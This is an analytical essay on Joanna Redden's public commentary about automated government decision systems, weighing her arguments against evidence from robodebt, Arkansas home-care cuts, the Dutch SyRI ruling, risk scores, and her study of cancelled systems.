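# Joanna Redden's public commentary on the harms of automated government

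## Joanna Redden and her public work on automated government

Joanna Redden is a media and data scholar who studies what happens to people when governments use software to make, or help make, decisions about them. She is a professor in the Faculty of Information and Media Studies at Western University in London, Ontario. She previously taught at Cardiff University in Wales and at the University of Calgary, and her profile at Western's Rotman Institute of Philosophy also lists work as a reporter and as a researcher in documentary television and in politics. She directs the Starling Centre for Just Technologies and Just Societies with three Western colleagues, Alissa Centivany, Alison Hearn and Luke Stark. When the centre launched publicly in October 2024, she told Western News (2024) that she wanted its findings to reach policy makers. She has since received a Dorothy Killam Fellowship, which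 pays $80,000 a year for two years of research time (Western News, *Joanna Redden awarded Dorothy Killam Fellowship for AI research*, 2026).

Redden also co-founded the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff, and she lists herself as its co-director on her author page at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The Lab studies datafication, the process of turning everyday activities into data that organisations can collect, analyse and use in decisions, and particularly who gains and who loses power as a result. Since 2017 it has kept a Data Harm Record, which Redden (2018), in *The Harm That Data Do*, described as a running log of problems with automated systems reported from across the globe. The Lab also carries out investigations. For *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018), a report that Redden co-wrote, the team used freedom of information requests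 and case studies from places such as Bristol, Kent and the London borough of Hackney to find out how British public services score citizens. Most of Redden's public commentary draws on these two kinds of work.

### Four terms

In *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, Redden defines an automated decision system (ADS) as a technical system that uses algorithms to help or replace a human decision maker. This definition is broad because it includes systems that only help. Canada's immigration department, for instance, uses an ADS to sort applications for temporary resident visas. The department told the Canadian Press, in a story CTV News ran as *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, that its automated systems cannot reject an application or recommend a rejection. They still count as ADS because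 they help determine who is eligible.

Predictive analytics uses past records to estimate what a person or place will do or suffer next, often as a risk score. British councils have used software to mark some benefit claims as "high risk" for fraud.

A false positive is a case that a system flags wrongly, such as an honest claim that a council's software marks as high-risk. Staff then double-check the claim, and the claimant may wait longer without ever learning why. A system can produce many false positives even when it is right most of the time. In an invented example, a council receives 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and its software catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claims. The software sorts about 95 per cent of all claims correctly, but it flags 495 honest claims and only 90 fraudulent ones, so more than four in five of the claims it flags are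 honest.

A data harm is damage that people suffer because of how organisations collect or combine data about them, or use it to judge them. In Arkansas, for example, a state algorithm cut the weekly hours of home care for people with severe disabilities. The term also covers harm done without any mistake, as when a company sells an accurate list of people with dementia to anyone who wants to target them. Redden included such lists among her examples.

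### From Scientific American to the Killam fellowship

Redden first wrote about the subject for general readers in "Six ways (and counting) that big data systems are harming society", published in The Conversation on 7 December 2017. Her best-known article appeared in the November 2018 issue of *Scientific American*, an American popular science magazine. It opened with "robo debt", the Australian government's automated pursuit of supposed welfare debts, and went on to cases in the Netherlands, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Several of these disputes were unresolved at the time. Nobody had yet challenged robo debt in federal court, and the Australian government was planning to expand the programme.

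The article exists in two versions, so it helps to check which one is being quoted. The web text, Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do*, includes events from 2019 and 2020, among them court defeats for the Australian and Dutch governments. Redden also softened her argument slightly in light of events. In 2018 she wrote that relying on legal systems alone "is usually not enough". In the later text she writes that it "can take years", which fits the evidence better, since the courts did eventually rule against both governments. She also added a line about how data systems belong to longer histories of discrimination and violence to the ending, which had originally covered only dissent and collaboration.

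In August 2020, Redden commented in the Guardian, a British newspaper. The government had just dropped an algorithm that set pupils' grades for A-levels, the school-leaving exams, and reporters were asking where else public bodies used such tools. Marsh (2020), in *Councils scrapping use of algorithms in benefit and welfare decisions*, reported on 24 August that 20 councils had stopped using them. The Guardian had earlier found that one in three councils used algorithms to help with decisions on benefit claims. It now presented its own count alongside research on abandoned systems by the Data Justice Lab and the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation.

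Redden also wrote about that research with Anna Grant of the Carnegie UK Trust in *The MJ*, a British trade magazine for council managers. The article probably dates from 2020 as well, since Redden and Grant explained why they were doing the study but had no results yet. The tone is gentler than in Redden's writing for the general public. She and Grant said that public bodies need support to ask their suppliers better questions, and that those offering it should recognise how short of time and money these bodies are. They presented officials who had abandoned a system as people others could learn from.

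In 2022 Redden took part in *Databite No. 148*, a conversation held by Data & Society, an independent American research organisation. The audience was probably researchers and activists. Ranjit Singh, a researcher at the organisation, talked with Redden and Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore who directs a legal clinic. The hosts gave three motives for governments to automate: computers do routine work fast, they may decide more accurately, fairly or consistently than people, and they let a government take a decision out of politics, or appear to, by leaving nobody with discretion over it. This is a fair statement of the case Redden argues against, and the third motive matters for her reply.

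The study of abandoned systems came out on 21 September 2022. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) announced it, reporting 61 cancelled projects across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. Redden explained the study to general readers in The Conversation the same day. Her article makes the three-part argument that she repeats in her later interventions. It also introduces her phrase "a politics of care", by which she means that governments should examine a system's effects on people before adopting it, listen to criticism and accept independent review.

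In April 2024, Redden's team released the Tracking Automated Governance (TAG) register, a public list of 303 automated tools, nearly all of them in Canadian federal agencies. Parliament was then studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed law that it never passed. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) names four people who built the register with her: Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann. Redden had spent two years compiling the list from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. In an interview for a story of 11 April, she told The Canadian Press, the national news agency, that this kind of work is "very difficult for those on the outside". The same month, she and Fenwick McKelvey, who teaches at Concordia University in Montreal, wrote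 *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* for The Conversation. They complained that AIDA would not bind the government itself and that ministers had rushed it without meaningful consultation.

On 24 April Redden and McKelvey signed an open letter to the industry minister, ICLMG's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), along with 32 other individuals and 24 organisations, ranging from Amnesty International to a marketing trade association. In both texts the writers ask for AIDA to go back for the "redrafting it so clearly requires". The shared wording suggests a common campaign, so the letter is better evidence of how many people agreed with her about the process than of independent criticism. According to the letter, the signatories' substantive concerns varied.

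I found less public commentary from Redden after 2024. *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects* (2025), a Canadian Press report carried by Global News, describes her database as an earlier attempt at such a register but includes no comment from her. In autumn 2025, *The Hill Times*, a newspaper for Ottawa's political class, published an opinion piece under her name about the AI Strategy Task Force and "30-day sprint" that Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, had announced that September. The same piece appears under McKelvey's name at *The Hill Times*, which had published it by 19 November, and under the name of the researcher Renee Sieber, so the three probably wrote it together. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced the publication of the government's register on 28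 November.

Redden's most recent remarks date from March 2026, when news of her fellowship came out. She told Western News that the federal government had documented more than 400 uses of AI. She still found too little public information about how the systems work and what effects they have, "too few protections or mechanisms to ensure redress when harm occurs", and too little meaningful consultation. She had raised the same themes in 2022, before the government register existed.

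### The three-part argument

Redden offered three reasons why governments that use ADS need more transparency, more accountability and more public involvement:

1. The systems can cause a lot of harm.
2. Governments introduce them faster than anyone can put the necessary protections in place.
3. The people affected have too little opportunity to decide democratically whether governments should use them and, if so, how.

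The second reason depends on the first, since protections matter only where people could be harmed. The third doesn't depend on the other two.

Taken literally, the first premise is easy to prove, since one family bankrupted by a false accusation of benefit fraud shows that an ADS *can* do great harm. But a government could agree and change nothing, because human officials also make false accusations. The premise supports new safeguards only if the harm is serious and recurrent, and if automation adds to what officials would have done anyway. This last condition is difficult to show, and Redden's own account makes it harder. In 2018 she traced robo debt in significant part to an old habit of dividing citizens into "deserving" and "undeserving", and if that habit causes the harm, the harm would continue after the software was switched off.

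In the *Scientific American* article, Redden argued that when an algorithm takes over from an official, the people affected lose someone who might have listened and corrected the mistake. Automation also increases the scale. According to reports she cited, Australia went from 20,000 debt notices a year to as many as 20,000 a week. On this view, the software applies an existing prejudice to far more people with far fewer checks. Whether that is right can only be settled by examining particular systems.

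The second premise compares how fast systems arrive with how fast protections do, so it needs evidence about both. It also needs a list of the protections that count, which Redden supplied. She said that agencies should have to prove that a system is accurate, effective, safe and lawful. At a minimum, people should be able to find out whether an ADS has used their data, and should have the resources to challenge a wrong assessment. Anyone can use such a list to check the premise country by country and year by year, and the premise may well become false somewhere. In 2022 she named Canada as a country that had yet to move towards a register of ADS. Canada now has an AI register, which meets part of her demand for openness but does not by itself help people challenge wrong assessments.

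Redden's statement that systems arrive faster than protections "can be implemented" is also ambiguous. It could mean that protections cannot keep up, in which case governments should slow down, or only that they have not kept up so far, in which case governments could continue at the same pace and spend more on oversight. Her recommendations mostly concern what should happen before a system goes live, which suggests that she would accept the delay.

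The third premise combines a factual claim with a moral one. The factual claim is that people seldom get a say, and often cannot even ask for one, because they learn of a system only after it has gone wrong or after a public row. The moral claim is that they ought to have a say beyond their vote in elections. Neither claim is about error. Accuracy concerns how well a system answers the question it is given. It doesn't settle whether a government should ask that question about those people at all, or what it may do to them with the answer.

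One of Redden's cases comes from New Zealand, where the Ministry of Social Development wanted every social service provider to hand over data about its clients as a condition of public funding. Charities objected that refugees and victims of domestic violence might avoid seeking help for fear of being identified, and they blocked the plan. Accurate records would have frightened these people just as much, and probably more, so a better algorithm would not have solved the problem. Someone had to be able to refuse, and Redden asks for this when she writes that communities should have the option to name areas where they do not want ADS.

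Redden's position here also conflicts with the third motive that Data & Society listed, taking decisions out of politics. A government that automates to be fairer can answer her first premise by showing that its system makes fewer errors than its officials did. A government that automates for the third motive has no such reply to her third premise, because she wants the decision to stay in politics. It can still argue that ministers answer to an elected parliament, and that people who commit fraud should not get to vote on the system that detects it. The strength of that objection depends on how much say she wants people to have, and her wording varies. In 2022 she wrote of people making "democratic decisions", but in 2024 and 2026 she mostly used the word "consultation", and a minister can ignore the results of a consultation.

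## Her case that automated systems harm people on welfare and under police scrutiny

*The Harm That Data Do* contains Redden's fullest argument that automation itself adds to the harm, based mainly on robodebt. She argues that automated systems will always make some mistakes. Officials used to catch some of these by investigating each case, but the Australian government removed that step. The accused then had to find the mistakes themselves, often with little time or money. Redden thinks governments accepted this partly because they already saw some citizens as undeserving. This claim about motive needs evidence of what ministers and officials were thinking. Redden had little of it in 2018, but a royal commission has since published a good deal.

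Redden based her claim about mistakes on the mathematician Simon Williams, who had said of robodebt that there will always be false positives and false negatives (cases that a system misses). In the 2018 text of her Scientific American article, she next said that seemingly random mistakes can turn out to be discriminatory. In the later web text, she drew the more practical conclusion that governments should review such programmes far more closely and debate them before they start.

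### How robodebt created debts

The Australian government ran robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019, though Redden gives 2016 as the start. Australian benefits depend on what claimants earn in each fortnight, which they report every two weeks. The software took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Murphy (2021) called this income averaging in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment on the first class action settlement.

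Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings, correctly reporting zero each time. The software averages her A$26,000 income over all 26 fortnights, so it shows her earning A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she reported nothing. She therefore appears to have left A$13,000 undeclared. The government would then ask her to repay whatever benefits she would have lost on such earnings, although she owes nothing.

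If she had earned the same amount every fortnight, the average would have been right. Redden pointed out that the method failed people with casual or part-time work, and Murphy thought this should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers. Robodebt is weak evidence for Redden's starting point, that mistakes are inevitable, because the errors Williams had in mind occur even in a sound system, whereas anyone could have predicted this one with simple arithmetic.

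Robodebt is much better evidence for what she says about the burden of proof. Before the scheme, a person investigated when the computer found a possible overpayment. Under robodebt, claimants got a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures by a set date. If they didn't reply or sent too little evidence, the software treated the average as their real income, even though it was too crude to prove a debt. Redden described people spending hours on the phone and hunting for payslips up to seven years old. The court's evidence also showed that people often struggled to find such records.

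Redden reported that the department sent up to 20,000 notices a week, and that a social service organisation found a quarter of those it investigated were wrong. At that rate, the department would have sent 5,000 wrong notices in each of its busiest weeks. But people probably sought help more often when their notice looked wrong, so the true share may have been lower. She also cited a Senate inquiry that found "a fundamental lack of procedural fairness", and newspaper reports of at least one suicide.

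Better figures later emerged in court. According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may still have owed money, since a debt can lack a legal basis and still be roughly right. About 254,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got no money from the first settlement. Some had never paid anything, but about 202,000 got nothing because their debts were not based on averaging. The government had worked out these debts largely from payslips, bank statements and other information the claimants supplied, so the scheme did find some real overpayments.

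### What the courts and the royal commission added

Redden writes in the web text that a judge ruled the system unlawful in 2019. But the court declaration that year, which the government agreed to on 27 November in a test case called *Amato*, was only that one averaged debt was invalid. A declaration covering everyone in the class action followed in June 2021, when Murphy approved the settlement.

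Redden also says that the class action settled for $1.2 billion in 2020. The agreement was reached that year, and newspapers reported the same sum, as in The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). But only A$112 million of it, including legal costs, was a new payment by the government. The rest was refunds and cancelled debts, money the government should never have demanded.

Another fact in the judgment is a bigger problem for her argument. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed. Redden argues that algorithms "eliminate corrective feedback from those affected", but here officials received the feedback and ignored it. Putting an investigator back on each case would have helped many claimants, but it wouldn't have fixed the department's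 disregard for the tribunal's decisions.

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to call it a "stuff-up". The government set up a royal commission in August 2022, and its July 2023 report showed that officials had been warned of legal problems. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quoted the report's account at length. According to that account, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the cabinet proposal said that no new legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

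In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the commission wrote that officials conceived the scheme "in this climate". This supports Redden's point about "undeserving" citizens better than anything in her article. It doesn't settle how much the attitude mattered, because the government also expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through robodebt, and a minister with no dislike of claimants might have wanted those savings too.

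The commission's documents led two claimants to challenge the 2021 settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was. The government settled again, so no court has decided that allegation. Attorney-General Rowland then called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* and blamed the rival party that had introduced it. In 2018 the department was still defending robodebt, saying it had made changes in response to early criticism.

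Beach approved the new deal on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the A$112 million, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people registered, and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Most claimants who had repaid money on an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The deal also covers people who became mentally ill after a robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

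Another law keeps the payments from counting as income for tax or benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), so the government cannot take any of the money back that way. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that parliament passed the bill that September. According to the estimates given to Beach, the fixed payments will be finished by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after robodebt ended.

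### Arkansas and the Netherlands

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. Then the state's Department of Human Services had them help each person fill in a questionnaire and enter the answers into a computer, and an algorithm set the hours. Seven people sued, six of whom had lost more than 30 per cent of their weekly hours. State officials defended the algorithm as fair and objective, and it's true that two nurses may well give different hours to people with the same needs. But a formula that treats people consistently can still give them too little care, and the plaintiffs said the cuts had damaged their health.

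Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, needed a court order to get information about the algorithm, and he found numerous problems in it. In May 2018 a judge ordered the department to stop using it, and held the department in contempt when it refused. According to Scientific American's web text, the department stopped using the algorithm later that year. The case involved seven litigants, so it doesn't establish how many people across the state lost or gained hours, but it does show how hard it was for people who lost hours to find out why.

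The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) linked records about citizens to identify those likely to commit fraud. Opponents argued that it treated everyone as guilty until proven innocent, and in 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The state's defence in court, which Redden's article doesn't include, was that it needed the system to fight fraud and that the law contained enough privacy safeguards. The judges accepted the aim of fighting fraud but found the law too opaque for anyone to check how the system worked.

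The SyRI ruling did not require proof that the system had accused an innocent person, so it supports Redden's view that a government can wrong people by how it uses their data, even without a mistake. A separate Dutch system, a tax authority algorithm, wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, according to Recanati's *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (2024).

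### Face recognition and reoffending scores

Redden's evidence on policing and the courts comes from two American studies that are now old. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. The software made the fewest mistakes on white men and the most on darker-skinned women. Redden linked such errors to wrongful arrests. However, classifying a face by sex is a different task from matching it to a police photograph, so the study gives reason to suspect police software but did not test it.

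In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, while some of the most accurate showed little difference. Redden was right to worry about more than one kind of software, but her 2018 statement that these technologies "routinely fail to identify nonwhite faces" was too sweeping. Which product a police force buys matters a great deal. None of these results show how well the products on sale today work.

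In the other study, from 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly marked Black people as high-risk about twice as often as white people. Redden suggested that the weights given to employment, poverty and family history might explain the gap, though she noted the model was secret.

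Defenders of such scores reply that when groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for everyone can mathematically produce different false positive rates. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. In an invented example, a tool marks defendants as high-risk or low-risk, and in every group 70 per cent of those marked high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those marked low-risk. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with 500 future reoffenders in A and 300 in B. To keep those percentages, the tool must mark 600 people in group A as high-risk and 200 in group B. In group A, 180 of the 500 people who never reoffend get a high score, a false positive rate of 36 per cent. In group B, 60 of 700 do, or about 9 per cent.

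Marking fewer people in group A as high risk could equalize the false positive rates, but a high score would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. A tool generally cannot achieve both kinds of equality unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or it makes no mistakes. So a gap like the one ProPublica found can appear even if the tool gives no unusual weight to poverty or family history.

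This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest, and Redden had already warned that data from an unequal world will reflect its inequality. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asked whether the tool would be just even if there were no racial gap, since courts would still be locking people up for things they had not yet done. He thinks the debate about discrimination has drawn attention away from protections such as explanations and appeals, which he finds are especially often missing where governments automate accusations of welfare fraud. If he is right, robodebt supports Redden's argument better than COMPAS does.

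Redden hasn't always distinguished between the two studies. In 2022 she wrote that face recognition and risk assessment tools are more likely to "wrongly identify people with darker skin ...". Risk assessment tools don't identify people, and the ProPublica finding she had cited was about race, not gender.

### Why agencies automate

Redden spoke with Ranjit Singh and Michele Gilman on 11 May 2022 as part of Data & Society's *Conversations on The Datafied State* (2022). The hosts warned that automating decisions to make them faster, more accurate or more removed from politics can make them harder to oversee and correct. Redden's own writing that year puts more emphasis on money. In her article, she wrote that agencies were turning to ADS to cut costs, become more efficient and target resources. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) likewise began their report on cancelled systems by discussing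 the pressure on public finances.

If departments automate mainly to save money, the loss of the human check is predictable, because investigators cost money and departments will be tempted to cut them first. Recanati gives a more favourable reason for automating, that it could help overstretched caseworkers and get benefits to more people. A department with that aim would keep its caseworkers and give them better tools.

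### Failed cases and fallible caseworkers

Redden is open about choosing cases that went wrong. *Data Harm Record* (Redden, Brand and Terzieva, 2020) collects harms from uses of big data, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Data Harm Record* (2021) gives the aim as learning "from where things have gone wrong". Such a list can show how systems fail, but not how often, because it leaves out the ones that work.

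Redden doesn't answer this objection directly. She could say that she claims only that these systems *can* do great harm, which examples are enough to show. She could add that nobody can work out a failure rate until governments publish what they use, and she does ask for maps of government data systems. Those replies would answer the objection for most of the article, but not for her statement that designers and administrators "routinely fail" to appreciate the limits of their systems, because "routinely" is a claim about frequency. She credits that statement to other researchers without naming them.

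The other objection is that human caseworkers make mistakes too. Redden heard a version of it at CELCIS's *Emerging Insights* webinar on child protection. Rhema Vaithianathan, who builds risk models, described caseworkers contradicting each other about whether there was drug use in the same home. Vaithianathan's colleague Emily Putnam-Hornstein reported over 20 per cent fewer deaths and near-deaths in three Los Angeles offices where software alerted supervisors to the riskiest investigations. This is the developers' own account, but it describes the kind of success that the Data Harm Record would never include.

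Redden says in the article that data systems will always make errors, so "human feedback becomes essential". She doesn't claim that officials are more accurate than software, and she doesn't compare their error rates. She could cite a study of child welfare screening, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in which results improved when staff could override the software's recommendations. This worked best with staff who had learned to make the decisions without the software.

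She could also answer that automated errors reach more people. A careless caseworker harms the people on her own list, while robodebt's one bad formula produced unlawful debts for 433,000 people. But Narayanan notes that bias is easier to measure in a central system than in many separate human decisions, and the same is true of other errors. Because robodebt used one rule, lawyers could challenge that rule, and the government could then trace the debts and refund them, which nobody could have done for 433,000 separate misjudgements. A great deal therefore depends on how quickly the government acts once someone has found an error, and in Australia it took at least two and a half years.

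## What she concludes from systems that governments cancelled

Redden studied cancelled government systems with Jessica Brand, Ina Sander and Harry Warne of the Data Justice Lab. Their report, *Automating Public Services* (2022), starts from the idea that officials can't dismiss a cancellation the way they can dismiss critics for looking for failures, because they switched the software off themselves after paying for it and had good reason to keep it. They wrote that the cancellations challenge the belief that such systems "always deliver without issue". A single failure would refute that belief. Their more interesting claims are about why governments cancel systems, and how often the reason is that the software didn't do its job.

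### How the team found 61 systems

The team did its main research between February and September 2020. They asked researchers and campaigners in each country about cancelled systems, then searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites for more. They wrote 12 detailed case studies, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people. Where officials would not talk, they relied heavily on published material.

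Of the 61 systems counted as cancelled, agencies had already put 31 into use, had piloted or tested nine, and were still planning three. The other 18 entries are bans or moratoriums, mostly on face recognition. Thirteen American cities passed such bans. The team classed many of them as pre-emptive, so some entries may record a political decision about a technology that the local police had never used. But the team also noted that police in those places may already have tried the software through companies such as Clearview AI.

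North America accounts for 33 of the 61 entries, the United Kingdom for 10, the rest of Europe for 11, and Australia and New Zealand for seven. Thirty-two are in policing and law, and 17 of those involve face recognition. Another 12 concern welfare and benefits, five child protection, four education and three immigration. A few entries stretch the definition of an ADS. HealthSMART, for example, was an expensive failure of a kind that governments had long before people worried about algorithms. The Australian state of Victoria abandoned the electronic health record project in 2012 after its cost grew from A$240 million to A$566 million.

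The team recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced a cancellation, so one system can count in several rows of this table:

| Factor | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
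| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

Of the 19 cases the team classed as "legal action", nine were city council bans and ten were legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still undecided, and in the last the agency gave up before the court could review the system.

### From the A-level grades to the final report

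Redden first presented the research to a wide audience during the row over A-level grades. The pandemic prevented pupils from sitting their exams in 2020, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to estimate the results they would have got. It drew on teachers' predictions, class sizes and each school's past grades, and it lowered almost 40 per cent of the grades that teachers in England had given, some of which were perhaps generous. Because the algorithm was built to mirror earlier results, an excellent pupil could lose marks if previous pupils at the school had done badly.

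Redden told Marsh that what had happened in education was "not unique", and that failure to consult the people affected was a recurring factor in cancellations. But the A-level case was very unusual in other ways, because the algorithm judged a whole year group at once, including the children of well-connected parents, and pupils could compare the result with their teacher's grade. The government dropped it within days, whereas robodebt lasted four years. If governments act faster when the people hurt are numerous, visible and influential, many bad systems that affect poorer people will still be running, and a count of cancellations will miss them.

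The version for council managers was more practical. In *Learning from cancelled systems*, Redden and Grant reported that six months of research had found more than 50 paused or cancelled systems. They stressed problems that would matter even to a manager who doesn't think of software as a question of justice: some agencies had found their systems less useful than expected, and others had so many errors that staff had more work than before.

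In The Conversation in 2022, Redden wrote that one of the study's most important findings was "how often systems are cancelled because they are not as effective as expected". The table puts effectiveness first, but it has no row for failure to consult, the factor she had singled out in the Guardian two years earlier. The closest row is protest, but people may protest whether or not anyone has consulted them.

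The final report contains good examples of the problem. Boston's school officials used an algorithm from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to make school start times fairer. They hadn't involved parents from the outset, and many parents said the new times would disrupt their work and family lives. The mayor cancelled the plan, and officials began drawing up new schedules with parents. Officials need to ask parents what they would accept, because an algorithm can't work that out just by finding an efficient timetable.

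### Hackney's family profiles

In 2015 Hackney council began using the Early Help Profiling System, made by the company Xantura. The software combined records of school attendance and attainment, health, housing and families' economic circumstances to give each family a risk score. It was meant to find children at risk of neglect or abuse early enough for social workers to help. If a family's score passed a threshold, social workers got an alert and a report. After two years of testing, they received a monthly list of up to 20 families.

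The council dropped the scheme in 2019. It said that it had not seen the expected benefits, that it had less data than it first thought, and that the data varied in quality. Redden and colleagues also found reports that the software was incompatible with other council systems.

Earlier, in 2018, the trade press had reported that the alerts led to support for 400 families and saved staff time on research. At 20 families a month, reaching 400 would take at least 20 months, so the figure may include families from the testing period or from other councils in the scheme. More importantly, there is no public estimate of how many of these families social workers would have found anyway, or of whether their children became safer. Hackney's decision is good evidence that the council didn't think the product was worth more money, but it isn't evidence that the product harmed anyone.

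Families did not know the council was using their data in this way. Xantura argued that the system would work less well if they did. That may be true, but the secrecy left parents unable to correct a mistake or object, and better data would not have changed this. On this point, the Hackney case supports Redden's argument about democratic say more than her argument about effectiveness.

### Risk scores for benefit claims

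The council software that marks some benefit claims as high-risk is called risk-based verification. In 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions invited councils to use it for housing benefit and council tax benefit. Low-risk claimants would only have to pass essential checks, such as proof of identity. Medium-risk claimants would go through the usual checks, and high-risk claimants might face a credit check, a home visit or demands for more documents. The scheme was supposed to speed up most claims and free staff to look for fraud in the rest.

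North Tyneside stopped using its system in 2019. The software often marked low-risk claims as high-risk without giving a reason, and staff usually could not work it out. The mistakes delayed payments to an unknown number of people. Bristol gave up its system in September 2020, after nearly six years, because it had not saved the expected staff time and had identified very few fraudulent claims. Officials at two other councils told the researchers anonymously that their systems made no real difference or cost too much.

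Other reasons had little to do with the software's quality. Harrow pointed to Universal Credit, the national benefit that was replacing housing benefit for many people and leaving councils with fewer but more complicated claims. A council might reasonably drop a tool that worked well if there were few claims left for the tool to sort.

Marsh's figure of about 20 councils that stopped also needs to be compared with the number that used such software. In 2019, according to The Guardian's *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions*, 140 of 408 councils had bought software of this general kind. A later survey, *Nearly 1/2 councils in UK use algorithms to help make claims decisions* (Marsh and McIntyre, 2020), found that 100 of 229 councils had used or were using automated systems. Both figures include tools for other purposes, and the second mixes past users with current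 ones, so neither is the right denominator, but they suggest that considerably more councils kept their software than dropped it.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gave the most direct reply to Redden on these tools. Bonner (2023), then a deputy commissioner there, reported on its inquiry into 11 councils, chosen for their location and the size of their benefits workload. The regulator found no evidence that the algorithms had harmed claimants or cost them money. It understood that staff were meaningfully involved before any final decision. Many suppliers said their products were simple algorithms for cutting paperwork and used no AI or machine learning.

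This seriously weakens any attempt to treat the council tools as a smaller British version of robodebt. Redden and colleagues had already drawn part of this distinction, noting that the British tools, unlike the others they studied, did not automatically send out accusations. But Bonner describes consulting councils, suppliers and the department, and doesn't mention claimants. A wrong score can also delay a payment even when a person is involved in the final decision, because the score determines how many checks come first. Given the inquiry, serious and widespread harm is unlikely in those 11 councils, but smaller harms did occur in at least one place, North Tyneside.

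### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police used two systems. PredPol, adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks, analysed ten years of crime reports by type, place and time. It then mapped the 500-foot squares of the city where it predicted crime over the next 12 hours, and officers used the maps to plan patrols. Operation LASER, which began in 2011, targeted gun and gang violence by marking zones for extra patrols and listing individuals to watch.

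To rank these people, analysts gave five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, and five for each violent crime arrest or incident involving a gun in the previous two years. They added one point for every "quality" contact with the police. Five such contacts counted as much as an arrest for a violent crime, so a man in a heavily policed district could move up the list without doing anything new. Those with the most points became priorities for patrols, which made further contact, and a higher score, more likely.

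The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, had campaigned against the systems for years. Its members obtained records, attended the police commission's weekly meetings, and called for the department's inspector general to investigate. In a March 2019 report, the inspector general criticised weak oversight and inconsistent criteria. The report found that the targeted crimes had generally fallen as police presence increased, but results differed by area and period. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions. Officers had used the programme so inconsistently that nobody could tell how well it worked.

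The department had suspended LASER in August 2018, though the public only found out the following spring. It dropped PredPol in April 2020. The police chief blamed the pandemic's financial strain, and the campaigners credited their own work. Both may be right, since a programme with many opponents and no proven benefit is an obvious one to cut when money is short.

The Los Angeles police ran the systems for years without collecting the information needed to judge whether the predictions were right, which is arguably worse for them than proof that the predictions were wrong. Two other forces in the study did collect it. The West Midlands police, in England, tested a tool for predicting gun and knife crime whose developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75 per cent. The tests found accuracy of 14 to 19 per cent for the West Midlands. Fixes raised the best case to between 25 and 38 per cent,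 and the force's ethics committee rejected further development. The German state of Baden-Württemberg spent four years and about €500,000 on a trial of burglary predictions and had outside researchers evaluate it. They found the software moderately effective in cities and ineffective in more rural areas, and the state decided that the money would do more good elsewhere.

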